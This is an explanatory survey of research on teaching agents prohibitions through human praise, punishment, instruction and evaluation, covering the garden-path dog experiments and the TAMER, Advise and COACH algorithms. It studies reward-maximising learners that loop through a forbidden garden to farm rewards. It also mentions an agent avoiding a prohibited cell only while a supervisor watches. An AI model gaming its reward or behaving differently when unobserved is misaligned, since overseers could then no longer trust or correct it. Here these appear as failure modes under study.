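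An ordinary reinforcement learning agent drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps during training. The agent trained with the new method had no violations because it didn't drive in the actual game until training was complete. That count excludes the 600 recorded episodes, which included some unsafe driving so that the world model could learn what it looks like. Someone must already have made those mistakes or staged them in a controlled way.

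The person answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes, only a few minutes more than without justifications. The justifications greatly reduced the time the trained car spent on the grass, but the car also covered less of the track because it slowed down for bends. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritize safety. Their proof shows only that training initially pushes the model harder to fit the answers about safety, not that the model will favor safety in every trade-off.

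Trade-offs remained in the experiments with several rules. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, each prohibition had its own training target. When the target for grass was 0.98 and the others were 1, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but it drove on the grass more often to keep its distance from both. Lowering the target for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

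Wrong answers matter most when they concern safety. The method still worked well when 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than about 15 per cent of those about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. Two people who answered the same questions disagreed on only 2 per cent of the pairs with an unsafe clip (not counting those that either skipped), compared with 23 per cent of the others.

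### Do teachers undo mistakes?

In Parenting, the agent decides when to ask for help. If it does not ask, the teacher has to notice a bad move and step in. *Teaching by Intervention* (Ho, Littman and Austerweil, 2017) studied how people intervene. In the study, 35 people trained an animated dog on a seven-by-four grid of tiles. The dog had to go to its own food bowl while avoiding the neighbour's bowl and two lawns. The teachers could pick up the dog during a move, or up to a second afterwards, and put it down on any tile.

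Ho and colleagues distinguished three teaching strategies. If the dog steps onto a lawn, the teacher can undo the move by putting the dog back, or correct it by putting the dog where the right move would have taken it. With backward chaining, the teacher puts the dog near its bowl, lets it master the last step, and then starts it further and further away.

On average, 59 per cent of teachers' interventions undid a mistake by putting the dog back where it had been, 15 per cent corrected the move and 27 per cent did something else. The dog usually ended up close to where teachers had picked it up, so backward chaining was probably rare.

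But the teachers intervened after only 66 per cent of the wrong moves, and also after 6 per cent of the right ones. If the same rate applied on the example grid, an agent that tried to enter X ten times would go uncorrected three or four times. A method that relies on the teacher to catch every dangerous move, such as the protocol program described earlier, could not guarantee safety with such teachers. Undoing a move can also come too late to protect a robot that breaks in water, since the dog could already be on the lawn when the teacher picked it up.

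What the learner gains from an intervention depends on how it interprets it. Suppose the agent moves right from (2,1) and the teacher puts it back. Ho and colleagues considered four interpretations:

- Reset: the move led into X as usual, and the agent then started again from (2,1).
- Transition: the move led back to (2,1), as if the agent had bumped into a wall.
- Interruption: the move does not count, and the agent learns nothing from it.
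- Disruption: the move led back to (2,1) and earned a punishment of −1.

In the simulations with Q-learning, undoing worked best when the teacher intervened after nearly every mistake, and the learner improved fastest when it treated interventions as punishments. Backward chaining held up better when the teacher intervened less often. Correcting worked less well than undoing because it moved the learner forward without the learner making the right move itself.

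With undoing, the reset, transition and interruption interpretations gave the same results, but this probably depends on the task. The simulated learner received rewards only at the bowls and started with all its estimates at 0, so a tile it never got to leave kept an estimate of 0 and never became attractive. On the example grid, every move loses a point, so the true values are negative and an initial estimate of 0 is too high. An agent that treated the intervention as an interruption would therefore keep trying to enter X.

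The dog was also programmed to improve at a fixed rate, whatever the teacher did, so the teachers could not learn which strategy worked. They might have intervened more often if the dog had kept repeating its mistakes. Stepping on a lawn is also a minor offence, and people may watch more closely when a mistake would destroy the robot.

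## The garden path: how people use praise and punishment

In the dog-training study described earlier, teachers could pick the dog up when it made a mistake, but often a teacher can only respond after the move, with something like "good" or "bad". A learner could try to collect as much praise as possible, or treat praise as a sign that it did what the teacher wanted. These two kinds of learner can behave very differently after the same feedback.

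### The task

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a task that separates the two. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported the two original experiments again, together with five new ones.

People train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts at S and should go into the house, H, by staying on the path and out of the garden, g:

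```
row 3    .   .   H
row 2    .   g   g
row 1    S   g   g
```

The correct route is up, up, right, right. A day of training ends when the dog enters the house. After each move, the teacher chooses a response on a scale from −1 to +1. The marked points are a mild electric shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and a few treats (+1).

The ban on the garden resembles a norm, since walking there does the dog no harm. Unlike X on the example grid, the garden offers no shortcut, because every direct route to the house takes 4 moves. The dog therefore has no reason to enter the garden unless the feedback gives it one.

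### Two learners

The reward-maximising learner treats the teacher's feedback f as its reward. If it acts optimally after an action, its Q-value for that action is the discounted sum of the feedback:

```
Q(s, a)  =  f  +  γ·f₁  +  γ²·f₂  +  …
```

The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the teacher's target policy π*, the behaviour that the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for every possible policy and updates these probabilities after each response:

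```
P(π* | history)  ∝  P(π*)  ×  P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*)  ×  P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*)  ×  …
```

In each state, it then takes the action that is most likely to be correct. In the version that Ho and colleagues tested with human teachers, the probability of a response is

```
P(f | the action was correct)    =  1 / (1 + e^(−2f))
P(f | the action was incorrect)  =  1 / (1 + e^(2f))
```

Treats therefore multiply the odds that the action was correct by about 7.4, and praise multiplies them by 2.7. If the teacher does nothing, the odds don't change. At S the dog can only go up or right, so if it starts undecided and gets treats for going up, it becomes 88 per cent sure that "up" is correct.

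This learner is designed to do what the teacher considers correct. It uses feedback only to learn what that is, so treats have no value to it in themselves.

### The six-move loop

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move, including moves that take the dog out of the garden, and −1 for every incorrect one. The dog could then walk in a circle:

| Move | Arrives at | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
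| Up | (1,2), path | +1 |
| Up | (1,3), path | +1 |
| Right | (2,3), path | +1 |
| Down | (2,2), garden | −1 |
| Down | (2,1), garden | −1 |
| Left | (1,1), start | +1 |

The dog is back where it started and has gained 2 points. Ng, Harada and Russell described this problem, a positive reward cycle, in 1999. A reward-maximising dog can repeat the cycle forever, whereas entering the house would end the treats. The same feedback is harmless for the action-signalling dog, because each response correctly labels one move.

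An even better loop starts at (2,3), next to the house. The dog steps down into the garden, left onto the path, up and then right, gaining 2 points in four moves. Entering the house immediately is worth 1. Going round once and then entering is worth −1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which is more than 1 if the discount factor is above about 0.74, so a dog with a lower discount factor would go straight into the house.

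A teacher can remove the loop by punishing more or by praising less. Without discounting, the punishment for one step into the garden has to be at least as large as the total praise for the three rewarded moves that follow. If the teacher gives praise worth 0.5 for each of those moves, the punishment would have to be at least 1.5, but the strongest punishment on the scale is 1. The penalty needed to keep this dog out of the garden depends on how much the teacher praises it elsewhere.

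### What 39 teachers did

In Experiment 1a of the 2019 paper, 39 people recruited online gave feedback on all 24 possible moves on the grid. A different dog made each move, so that the teachers would judge the move and not the dog's history.

Their total feedback over the six-move loop averaged +1.20. Ho and colleagues also examined five loops without relying on the numbers. They asked each teacher whether a dog would prefer certain sequences, such as two scoldings followed by four praises, to no feedback at all. For that sequence, 35 of the 39 said yes. They counted a loop through the garden as a positive cycle only if the teacher's answers implied that a dog would like it. By this standard, 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive cycle.

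The 2015 paper also reports 36 out of 39, but as the number of teachers whose feedback on the six-move loop totaled more than zero.

The scale mixes physical rewards with words, and people may use words to communicate and treats to reward. Experiment 1b tested this with 80 new teachers. Half had a purely physical scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half had a purely verbal one from harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 teachers produced positive cycles, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

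### Correct moves and permitted tiles

Most of the teachers in Experiment 1a fell into two groups. Fifteen marked moves as correct or incorrect, much as the action-signalling model assumes. Another 16 responded to the type of tile, rewarding any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punishing any step into the garden. The other 8 formed several smaller clusters. The boundaries are not sharp, since the 2015 analysis measured the similarity between teachers differently and produced groups of 17, 17 and 5.

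Most of the teachers who judged tiles had understood the task. Before training began, 11 of the 16 mentioned getting the dog to the house when they described the task in their own words. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden and would generalise.

Judging tiles is a natural way to teach a prohibition, but it says nothing about direction. If each kind of teacher gives feedback of +1 and −1 consistently, and the dog cares enough about later feedback, the outcomes are as follows:

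| | Reward-maximising dog | Action-signalling dog |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher marks correct moves | circles through the garden | walks to the house |
| Teacher marks permitted tiles | walks back and forth on the path | stays on the path, but cannot tell forwards from backwards |

If the bottom-right dog chose at random between the permitted moves, it would still reach the house, but it would take 16 moves on average instead of 4.

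The reward-maximising dog follows the rule better with the teacher who judges tiles. With that teacher, it can collect a treat on every move without leaving the path, so it has no reason to go through the garden. The other teacher punishes backward steps on the path, so the only loops that give the dog a net reward cross the garden.

### Teaching a dog that improves

People might stop rewarding the easy steps once the dog has learned them, which would remove the cycles. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people each train a single dog over eight days. The dog's moves were the same for everyone and improved each day, regardless of the teacher's feedback. On the last day, the dog walked the six-move loop. The total feedback for the loop was lower than in Experiment 1a but still positive, at +0.67.

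Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the average was +0.19, which could not be distinguished from zero. However, the teachers still gave about 0.43, nearly the value of ordinary praise, for the correct moves before the final one, so other loops may still have yielded a net positive reward.

### Teaching a dog that exploits the feedback

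In Experiment 3a, the feedback did affect the dog. Each of 180 people trained one of six kinds of learner for ten days of at most ten moves each. Four kinds maximised reward:

- two "model-free" learners, which found out by trial and error which moves led to rewards;
- two "model-based" learners, which knew the map and could plan ahead.

One of each pair started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which encouraged it to try new things. The remaining two kinds were action-signalling learners. One treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would be best if each tile had a fixed value of −1, 0 or +1. All the dogs made a random move 20 per cent of the time.

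Simulations had shown that all six kinds could learn the whole task in the time available. The simulated teacher who succeeded gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards, and nothing for correct moves along the way.

The human teachers got all six kinds of dog to keep mostly to the path, and the share of time on the path over the last four days did not differ detectably between them. But only the action-signalling dogs reliably learned to go into the house. The others stayed outside and collected rewards.

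The teachers did not cut the rewards for intermediate moves in response. They rewarded reward-maximising dogs about as much as action-signalling ones, and model-based dogs slightly more than model-free ones, although the model-based dogs were better at exploiting the rewards. In general, the better a learner was at maximising reward, the less often its teacher succeeded. Neutral dogs did better than optimistic ones because they tended to settle for rewards they had already found instead of looking for a profitable loop.

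Two further experiments, each with 180 new teachers, had similar results. In one the dogs made no random moves. In the other the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

People managed to teach the prohibition to both types of learner, but not the goal. Punishing the dog for stepping into the garden discourages that step whether the dog treats the punishment as a negative reward or as a correction. The goal is harder to teach because entering the house ends the rewards. A reward-maximising dog will go in only if the reward at the house is worth more than everything it could collect by staying outside.

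This is good evidence about the broad pattern of behaviour, but "mostly on the path" is a weak standard for a prohibition. In the version without random moves, the action-signalling dogs stayed on the path almost perfectly. For the other dogs, the estimated odds of staying on the path were about 27 to 1, with a wide margin of error, which would still mean a violation roughly once in 28 moves.

### How far the findings apply

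All the teachers were online workers who trained cartoon figures on nine tiles. They could not explain the task to the dog or show it the way, and they may have cared less about the result than a real owner would. Ten days of ten moves each may also be too short for a teacher to notice that the dog is exploiting the rewards and change strategy.

The dogs also had no rewards of their own, whereas a real dog gets tired or wants to go inside, and many artificial agents have a task reward. If each move carried a penalty of more than half a point, the four-move loop would no longer be worthwhile, even with feedback of +1 and −1. A reward at the house would help too, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it would have to be more than four times the reward for a correct move. Without discounting, no finite reward would be enough for a dog with unlimited time. Ho and colleagues leave the interaction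 between a teacher's feedback and a learner's own rewards to future work.

The experiments rule out pure reward-maximising teaching more firmly than they establish any particular alternative. The action-signalling model does not quite fit the teachers who judged tiles or the gradual decline in praise.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give a reason why people might teach this way. A daughter who shares her toys only to get her father's praise will stop when he is no longer there. If she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she may keep sharing without him. Likewise, an agent that avoids a prohibited X only to escape punishment has no reason to avoid it when nobody is watching, as in the DeepMind grid with the absent supervisor.

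### TAMER: predicting the teacher's response

Several algorithms avoid treating feedback as an ordinary reward. One of the best known is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) developed in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The agent learns to predict how the teacher will respond to each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted response. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, according to the project page at the University of Texas at Austin.

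The reasoning is that the teacher has already considered the long-term consequences, so the agent does not have to. TAMER also spreads each response over the agent's recent actions, because people take a moment to react. In Tetris, agents trained this way learned good policies about ten times as fast as the best agents that learned on their own. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to more complex inputs, such as images.

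On the garden path, a TAMER dog goes straight to the house if its teacher marks correct moves. At (2,3) it expects +1 for going right and −1 for going down, and it ignores any feedback it could collect later. If the teacher marked permitted tiles instead, the dog would still get stuck, because it would predict the same response for moving forwards and backwards. Ignoring later feedback also makes more work for the teacher, who has to punish the step onto a patch of ice beside X, not just the slide that follows.

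Another weakness of TAMER is that rewarding a correct action can make the agent stop doing it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) gave a small wheeled robot many rewards in quick succession to train it to stay still when it saw a ball. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

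TAMER treats a new reward as a measurement. If it predicts a response of 10 for staying and 5 for moving, a reward of 1 for staying lowers the prediction for staying, possibly to below 5. Similarly, a mild scolding after several harsh ones would make a forbidden move look less bad.

### Policy shaping: feedback as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C. Their algorithm, Advise, counts the labels for each action. If an action has Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is optimal, judged by its own labels alone, is

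```
C^Δ  /  ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )
```

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80 per cent and two give 94 per cent. The size of the response does not matter, and labels do not add up along a route, so the agent has no positive reward cycle to exploit.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward, which the garden-path dogs lacked. It works out from experience how likely each action is to be optimal, multiplies this by the probability from the labels, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at (2,1) on the example grid the agent's experience makes it 90 per cent sure that "right", through X, is best and gives "up" the other 10 per cent. Each time the teacher says "wrong" after "right", the odds shift towards "up" by a factor of 4:

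| "Wrong" labels for moving right | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 12% |

If the agent were 99.9 per cent sure, the teacher would need five labels just to make the two moves about equally likely. The labels are therefore evidence, which the agent weighs against its own experience. Enough of them can make a violation very unlikely but, unlike a block, they never rule it out.

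Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a five-by-five version of Pac-Man and a four-by-four version of Frogger, where the agent has to avoid cars and water. They used a programmed teacher, so that they could control how often it responded and how often it was right. The table shows cumulative reward over 300 episodes, on a scale where 0 is the result without feedback and 1 is the maximum:

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Labels turned into rewards |
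|---|---|---|---|
| After every move, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| After half the moves, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| After a tenth of the moves, always correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0 |

Advise did best where feedback was plentiful, and it avoided the large loss that reward shaping produced in Pac-Man when feedback was rare. But the comparison somewhat favoured Advise, because the algorithm was given the teacher's reliability and the teacher labelled moves exactly as the algorithm assumes. By contrast, about 16 of the 39 garden-path teachers would have labelled many backward steps "right".

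### COACH: feedback as advantage

TAMER and Advise assume that an action in a given state always deserves the same response. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. They told each teacher that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

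The dog behaved in character for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to +50, these were the responses to its first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Teachers who had seen the dog break the rule tended to praise the same step that the other teachers tended to criticize. A learner that treats the praise as a fixed label would classify the roundabout route as correct.

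MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

```
A(s, a)  =  Q(s, a)  −  V(s)
```

V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions that the learner's current policy would take in state s. Suppose that a teacher on the example grid counts each violation as a loss of 10 points. The direct route is then worth −14, a wandering 12-move route around X is worth −12, and the detour is worth −8. If the choice of route counts as a single action, the advantages are:

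| What the agent usually does | Direct route | 12-move route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 12-move route | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Detour | −6 | −4 | 0 |

People praise the 12-move route while the agent is still walking through X and criticize it once the agent has learned the detour. They also praise any action less as it becomes a habit.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the teacher's response f directly to change the policy:

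```
change in policy settings  =  step size  ×  f  ×  gradient of log π(a | s)
```

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. A small reward therefore never weakens a behaviour, as it can in TAMER. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy may be better.

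*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* proves that a variant called E-COACH converges whether the feedback is a reward, a policy label or an advantage.

The proof for advantage feedback in this 2021 paper uses the fact that the advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero. For the same reason, a teacher who gave pure advantage feedback would give nothing to a dog that always walked the six-move loop.

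The zeros in the table are a drawback for teaching prohibitions. A teacher who gave pure advantage feedback would not react when an agent that always crosses X crossed it again. The agent would learn to avoid X only if it happened to try something else and got praise for it.

The evidence shows that real teachers' feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but it does not show that the feedback equals the advantage. The "alright" dogs got strong criticism for doing what they always did, although the advantage of a habitual action is zero. In the garden-path experiments, dogs that had performed perfectly for a week still got praise.

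Advantage feedback also requires teachers to know what the learner currently does. Ho and colleagues found that people were good at this. Their daily ratings of the improving dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, but their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach their robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it. None of the five behaviours included a prohibition.

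The timing of feedback matters too. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the algorithm assigned each response to the action six decisions earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, used a delay of one decision, or just over a second. On the example grid, too short a delay could make a "bad" meant for entering X count against the move that leaves X.

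### Punishment as a message

The garden-path experiments studied teachers. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, looked at how people understand punishment. In four experiments, people:

- expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one;
- sometimes preferred the harmless punishment;
- readily looked for the message in a punishment;
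- expected learning to depend on how easy the message was to infer.

Two of these results concern what people expect to work, which may differ from what does. But they fit the way the garden-path teachers behaved, and they suggest that how large a penalty must be depends on how the agent interprets it. For a reward-maximising agent on the example grid, a penalty below 4 points has no effect, but an agent that treats punishment as a message from the teacher could learn to avoid X even if the punishment subtracted no points.

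What a learner infers from punishment also depends on what they think of the teacher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured what people concluded from watching an authority punish someone. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, selfish and biased the authority was, before and after learning of the punishment. Their earlier beliefs affected how much each rating changed. The same punishment can therefore convince one observer that the act was wrong and another that the authority is unfair. The action-signalling dogs could only conclude that the act was wrong, because their model of the teacher did not include bias.

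## Prohibited rooms: combining instruction and evaluation

The garden-path teachers could only react to the dog's moves. Many teachers would also tell a learner what to do, but an algorithm that accepts only praise and punishment can't use those instructions. Hsiung and colleagues built an agent that learns from both instruction and evaluation, and tested it on a grid with prohibited rooms.

The grid measures 5 by 10 cells. Each cell has one of five colours, which stand for types of room. The agent must reach a cell with the goal colour without entering a cell with a prohibited colour. It knows the map and can see the colours, but it can learn which colours to seek and which to avoid only from the teacher's feedback.

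### How the agent learns

The agent keeps one number for each colour, called a weight, which is its current estimate of the reward for entering a cell of that colour. It repeats these steps:

1. Treat the current weights as rewards and calculate the Q-value of every action in every cell.
2. Convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, and choose a move accordingly.
3. Receive an instruction or an evaluation from the teacher.
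4. Change the weights so that the resulting policy fits the feedback better.

An optimal Q-value assumes that the agent will take the best action on every later move. Hsiung and colleagues used the softmax Bellman operator, which instead averages over the later actions according to how likely the agent is to take them:

```
Q(s, a)   =  w(colour of s′)  +  γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)
π(a | s)  =  e^Q(s, a)  /  Σ e^Q(s, b)
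```

Here s′ is the cell the action leads to. The average changes smoothly with the weights, so the agent can calculate how to adjust each weight to make an action more or less likely.

An instruction names the correct action in a state. The agent stores every instruction and adjusts the weights to maximise the likelihood of all of them together:

```
L(w)  =  π(a₁ | s₁)  ×  π(a₂ | s₂)  ×  π(a₃ | s₃)  ×  …
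```

An evaluation is a number f for the action a that the agent has just taken. The agent adjusts the weights to reduce

```
loss  =  − f · log π(a | s)
```

As in COACH, praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. COACH changes the policy directly, but this agent changes the weights and derives its policy from them, so feedback about one cell affects what the agent does wherever that colour occurs.

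### One update by hand

Suppose X on the example grid is one colour and the ordinary cells are all another. The agent is at (2,1) and both weights are 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the discount factor is also 0, so the Q-value of a move is the weight of the cell it leads to. Moving right leads into X, and the other three moves lead to ordinary cells or leave the agent on one. Each move has a probability of 0.25.

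The agent moves right, and the teacher gives an evaluation of −2. For each unit added to the weight of X, log π(right) initially rises by 0.75, which is 1 minus the move's current probability. For each unit added to the ordinary weight, it falls by 0.75. With a step size of 0.5, the changes are

```
weight of X            0.5 × (−2) × 0.75     =  −0.75
weight of ordinary     0.5 × (−2) × (−0.75)  =  +0.75
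```

If the teacher instead names "up" as the correct move, log π(up) changes by only 0.25 per unit of either weight. The two kinds of feedback compare as follows:

| Feedback after the agent moves right | Weight of X | Ordinary weight | New probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Evaluation of −2 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 7% |
| Instruction "up" | −0.125 | +0.125 | 21% |

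The instruction has a smaller effect because it doesn't indicate what was wrong with moving right. It also makes left and down more likely by the same amount as up, because all three moves lead to the same colour. An agent that looks further ahead can tell these moves apart, since they start routes of different lengths to the goal.

Neither kind of feedback prevents the first violation here. The teachers in this experiment name the correct action only after the agent has moved.

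### Six programmed teachers

No person taught this agent. Hsiung and colleagues wrote six programs to act as teachers:

| Teacher | Feedback | Considers the agent's current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | the best action in that state | no |
| Myopic raw advantage | the action's advantage under the teacher's own optimal policy | no |
| Myopic ranked advantage | the same, converted to a whole number from −2 to 2 | no |
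| Myopic ranked path-cost | a rank for the action, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards, with an extra penalty for a violation | no |
| Forward-looking raw advantage | the action's advantage under the agent's current policy | yes |
| Forward-looking ranked advantage | the same, converted to a whole number from −2 to 2 | yes |

A myopic teacher uses a low discount factor and judges a move mainly by its immediate effect, while a forward-looking teacher gives a lot of weight to later effects.

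Hsiung and colleagues tested what the agent had learned by starting it from each of the 50 cells in turn and having it always take its most likely action. The first measure is the average number of violations before the agent revisits a cell or has visited every cell. The second is the share of starting cells from which it reaches the goal within 50 moves. Neither measure counts violations during learning, when the agent still chooses its moves partly at random.

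### Results over 50 seeds

Each result is an average over 50 runs with different random seeds. Hsiung and colleagues also varied the agent's own discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. They report results for two of the evaluating teachers:

| Teacher | Far-sighted agent | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking ranked advantage | reaches the goal, but with many violations | few violations, but hardly ever reaches the goal |
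| Myopic ranked path-cost | reaches the goal with few violations | few violations, but reaches the goal less often |

The next experiment combined instruction with the path-cost evaluations. At each step, the teacher chose between the two at random, with a fixed probability. The experiment covered seven proportions, from all instruction to all evaluation. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach the goal. A mix of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation looked like the best compromise.

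There is little reason to rely on the exact figure of 70 per cent, because Hsiung and colleagues describe the effect of the proportions as modest and tested them on only one kind of task. They also don't explain why instruction should be better at preventing violations and evaluation better at getting the agent to the goal. From the update calculated by hand, one might have expected the opposite, since the evaluation lowered the weight of X much more than the instruction did.

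### What the teacher means and what the agent learns

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the advantage teacher's poor results to a mismatch. The teacher judges a move by its long-term consequences, but the agent treats the feedback as the immediate consequence of its last action.

This could lead a teacher to praise a violation. Suppose a teacher on the example grid counts 50 points for reaching G, −1 for each move and −10 for each violation. At (2,1), the agent moves right half the time and up half the time. When it moves right, it goes through X and straight on to G, for a total of 37 points. When it moves up, it hasn't learned the detour yet, so it wanders until the episode ends, for a total of −20.

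The average of the two is 8.5, so moving right has an advantage of +28.5. A teacher who gives advantage feedback will praise the move, because this agent currently has no other way of reaching G. The agent takes the praise to be about the cell it has just entered and raises the weight of X.

A teacher who assumes the agent will behave perfectly after the move compares a total of 37 for moving right with 43 for the detour. Moving right is therefore worse even before the extra penalty for the violation is counted, so the teacher criticises it. The path-cost teacher works this way, so its feedback fits how the agent learns.

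A myopic agent may also never head for the goal, with either teacher. With a discount factor of 0.1, a goal reward of 10 is worth only 0.01 if the goal is four moves away, and small differences between the weights of permitted colours can outweigh that.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of the teacher matters most. The two teachers differ in whether they consider the agent's policy, how far they look ahead, and whether they add a penalty for violations. The paper doesn't include results for the myopic ranked advantage teacher, which has no extra penalty. Those results would help separate these explanations.

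### A prohibition stored as a weight

The agent learns a reward weight for a prohibited room, so a long enough detour can outweigh it, as with a fixed penalty. Suppose the agent on the example grid learned a weight of −1 for ordinary cells and 0 for G, and always takes the route with the highest total. The detour enters seven ordinary cells, so it scores −7. The direct route enters two ordinary cells and X, so the agent avoids X only if X's weight is below −5. On the larger board with the 12-move detour, the weight has to be below −9.

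An agent that has learned a weight of −7 will therefore avoid the prohibited room on the small board but enter it on the large one. The teacher could not have noticed this problem on the small board because a weight of −70 would produce the same route there.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem more generally. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each piece of feedback rules out some combinations of weights. Given the other weights, a demonstration of the detour on the small board shows that the weight of X is at most −5, and further demonstrations add nothing. A comparison can reveal more. If the teacher prefers a 30-move walk around X to the direct route through it, the weight of X must be at most −27.

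Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in their test environment. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives, but comparisons did best when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some uncertainty about the reward, for example about the value of a colour that does not occur there.

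Their solution is to teach in several environments. The algorithm first selects environments that reveal different things about the reward, then selects feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In new environments, agents taught this way lost much less reward than agents taught with uniformly chosen environments and feedback. A teacher who wants a prohibition to hold in other buildings should therefore include training buildings where obeying it requires a long detour.

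A single weight also leaves out much of what makes a prohibition a norm, including its context and how strongly people demand compliance. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that an ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish norms from personal preferences. The colour-based agent gives low weights both to a room the teacher merely dislikes and to a room nobody may enter. It also can't represent that a room is off limits only at night unless the room's colour changes.

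### Feedback about whole rooms

A follow-up paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let the teachers give feedback about which rooms are acceptable, instead of how to move through each one. With this feedback, the agent learned faster and performed better.

Room-level feedback suits a prohibition better because it names what is prohibited and leaves the agent free to plan its own route.

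In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish instructions, which give information about the desired policy, from descriptions, which give information about the reward. They found that the better choice depends on how much autonomy the agent has, and that instructions are better when it has little. For example, a robot that has to find its own way through an unfamiliar building needs to know which rooms to avoid, while one that waits for directions at each step has little use for a description of the rooms.

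Descriptions also did well in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving tasks. Descriptions of how good certain kinds of states and actions are, and comparisons between such descriptions, generally gave the best results. Descriptions were also less sensitive to errors. But a program generated this feedback from the true reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting it from people would be difficult.

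### How people choose between instruction and evaluation

The programmed teacher chose between instruction and evaluation at random, whereas human teachers are more systematic. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle, who also worked on the grid experiment, had people teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. When the robot proposed an action, the teachers could either evaluate it or tell the robot what to do. Most teachers (89.5 per cent) used both methods. Their choices depended on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far.

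Chi and Malle (2023) reported in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that growing trust in the robot also influences the choice between instruction and evaluation. People gave fewer instructions as the robot made fewer inappropriate responses.

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 32 people six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The robot succeeded in two videos and made a mistake, such as dropping onions outside the bowl, in the other four. After each video, people could judge the robot's behaviour as good or bad, or choose one of seven instructions, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". They tended to instruct the robot after mistakes and evaluate it after successes. They also gave feedback about shorter parts of the video when the robot made a mistake.

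The robot's mistake of putting dishwasher pods in the salad was partly an exception, because people used "bad" more often after it than after the other mistakes. One participant explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Of the mistakes in the study, this one most resembles breaking a prohibition, since the robot moved correctly but did something it should never do.

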